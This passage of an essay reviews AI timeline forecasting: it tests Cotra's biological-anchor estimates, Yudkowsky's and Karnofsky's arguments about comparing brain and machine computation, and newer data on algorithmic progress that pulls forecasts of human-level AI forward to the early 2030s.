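Cotra's central estimate for the lifetime anchor has held up less well. Her medians of 1e27 and 1e28 FLOP assume 2020 methods, so if methods have improved, a later run counts for more than its actual FLOP. Alexander reports that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, or 243 times over five years. At that rate, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 methods, more than ten times the higher median. At the slower rate Cotra assumed, about 30% a year, the equivalent is 2e27, between the two medians. Her range was wide enough that passing the median doesn't rule the anchor out, but nobody can now dismiss it just because no training run has used that much compute.

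Whether present systems count as transformative depends on what they can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest that METR's tests can reliably measure. These are mostly software tasks, and work in an ordinary job is often less well defined. Alexander writes that nobody has invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, treats AI systems working without help for several weeks on a software project as a future milestone.

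Today's most capable AI systems look more like the first of Cotra's two unlikely routes than the second. They began as networks much smaller than a brain that learned to predict the next token, which gives immediate feedback. Under the 20-token rule, a network with 1e11 parameters takes 1.2e24 FLOP to train and one with 1e12 takes 1.2e26, so GPT-4 falls within the range she thought implausibly small. Developers now add training on longer tasks, and it isn't clear how much of that an AI would need to replace a skilled worker. If it needs only a little, the lifetime anchor could be roughly right for a reason almost unrelated to how brains learn.

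### Whether brains and machines use computation alike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks agreement of that kind could only be a coincidence. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of invented conversations with forecasters, starting with Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would reach 1e13 operations per second, his estimate for the brain, and that human-level AI would follow at about that time. Supercomputers that fast arrived in 2008 without human-level AI.

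Yudkowsky says when AI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but nobody knew the third, so his forecast had no basis even if the graph was accurate.

Yudkowsky's best-known objection, which Alexander quotes in an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors* (2022), is an analogy with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people find the comparison of computation more convincing only because they know less about it.

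Karnofsky answered for Open Philanthropy, which had published Cotra's report. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as its useful power consumption rose, and if machines had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought that computation had something like this record and that power didn't. His reply is a reasonable defence of using compute to forecast AI, but a weaker one of using the brain to set the target, because AI can improve steadily with more compute even if human-level performance requires a thousand times the brain's total, or a thousandth of it.

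Yudkowsky's objection is also compatible with the sufficiency bound. He is confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind at least as powerful as a person's with fewer FLOP/s than the brain usefully performs. Neurons are slow (most fire well under 200 times a second), so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible. Neurons are also noisy, which makes them poor substitutes for exact components.

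He adds that the brain uses roughly half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation, and takes this as a sign that evolution hasn't perfected the brain's algorithms either. This argument is much less convincing than the one about speed, which concerns the operations themselves. Most of the energy goes into pumping ions back across membranes, so it is weak evidence of how many operations a good algorithm needs, and Yudkowsky himself warns against comparing watts with computation.

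Yudkowsky accepts the brain as an upper bound but not as an estimate. According to Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the debate, it would also be an upper bound for real developers if researchers always found the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after that compute became available. Machines should then match the brain by the time they have as much compute as it does, or earlier if the brain's algorithm is a poor one. Training runs since 2022 test this idea. If we use the standard figure of 1e24 FLOP for the brain, the idea fails, because AI training used that much years ago and the resulting systems were well below human level in most kinds of work. If we use the 1e27 FLOP of a more detailed simulation, it is too soon to tell.

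Chess suggests why researchers might fall behind. Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won on the old hardware with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have made the same win more than 1,000 times cheaper even with the old software. Hardware seems to have mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. But extra compute would hardly have helped anyone trying to reach the 2015 standard with 1995 software, because old algorithms stop improving as compute is added. A developer with the wrong algorithm could likewise fail to match the brain despite having plenty of compute.

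### How the forecasts have changed

In 2022, Alexander already gave the lifetime anchor more weight than Cotra did, raising it from 5% to 20% when he tried out her spreadsheet. But he noticed that the anchor's 1e24 FLOP was only slightly more than GPT-3 had used. If that were enough for human-level AI, he reasoned, OpenAI should have produced it by accident while working on GPT-4. He concluded that the comparison probably left out what people inherit from evolution. He wrote that Cotra's report as a whole moved his own forecast by more than literally zero, but he didn't say by how much.

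By 2026 he thought Cotra's original median of about 2050 for transformative AI was much too late, and he went back to find out why. Her predictions for AI spending and the price of computation had been fairly accurate. Her main error was in estimating algorithmic progress. She had relied largely on a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years, reasoning that nobody can directly optimise for a transformative task that no model can yet do. Later research found that the rate varies by a factor of ten between tasks and is faster for difficult ones.

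Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute (FLOP adjusted for better algorithms) grows 3.6-fold a year, as he says Cotra expected, covering that distance takes about 22 years. At the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's data, it takes under 12, which brings the date of AGI forward to about 2032. John Crox put the newer data into an updated version of Cotra's model and got 2030.

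The choice of biological comparison had almost no effect on Cotra's forecast. Alexander found that the very high and very low comparisons cancel out, and that keeping only the one for a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days barely changes the answer. The forecast's success or failure is therefore poor evidence about lifetime compute, which had a 5% weight and was at the low end of an enormous range.

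Alexander also reconsidered Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to AI to overtake any forecast based on scaling up deep learning, and Alexander thinks none has. In his view, the move in 2024 to models that spend more computation on thinking before they answer was a real change, but too small to overturn the framework. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median, because if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something better first. Alexander thinks he was right that the median was too late.

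This verdict may be premature. AGI doesn't exist yet, so no one knows whether deep learning will lead to it or how much compute that will take. Sarma and colleagues see the same problem in AGI forecasting as a whole, which has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. They find that forecasts by every method have moved earlier, with compute-based models now centred on the 2030s and the latest large expert survey on 2047, although the forecasts don't all define AGI in the same way.

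Cotra changed her mind well before most of this evidence came in. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median about ten years earlier, to 2040. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she had set a lower threshold for what counts as transformative. She had also become more hopeful that training with quick feedback would be enough. This last change brings her view of the compute needed closer to the lifetime anchor, because her estimate for networks that learn from quick feedback was the lowest of her three neural network estimates. It was still 1e32 FLOP, or 100 million times the standard lifetime compute.
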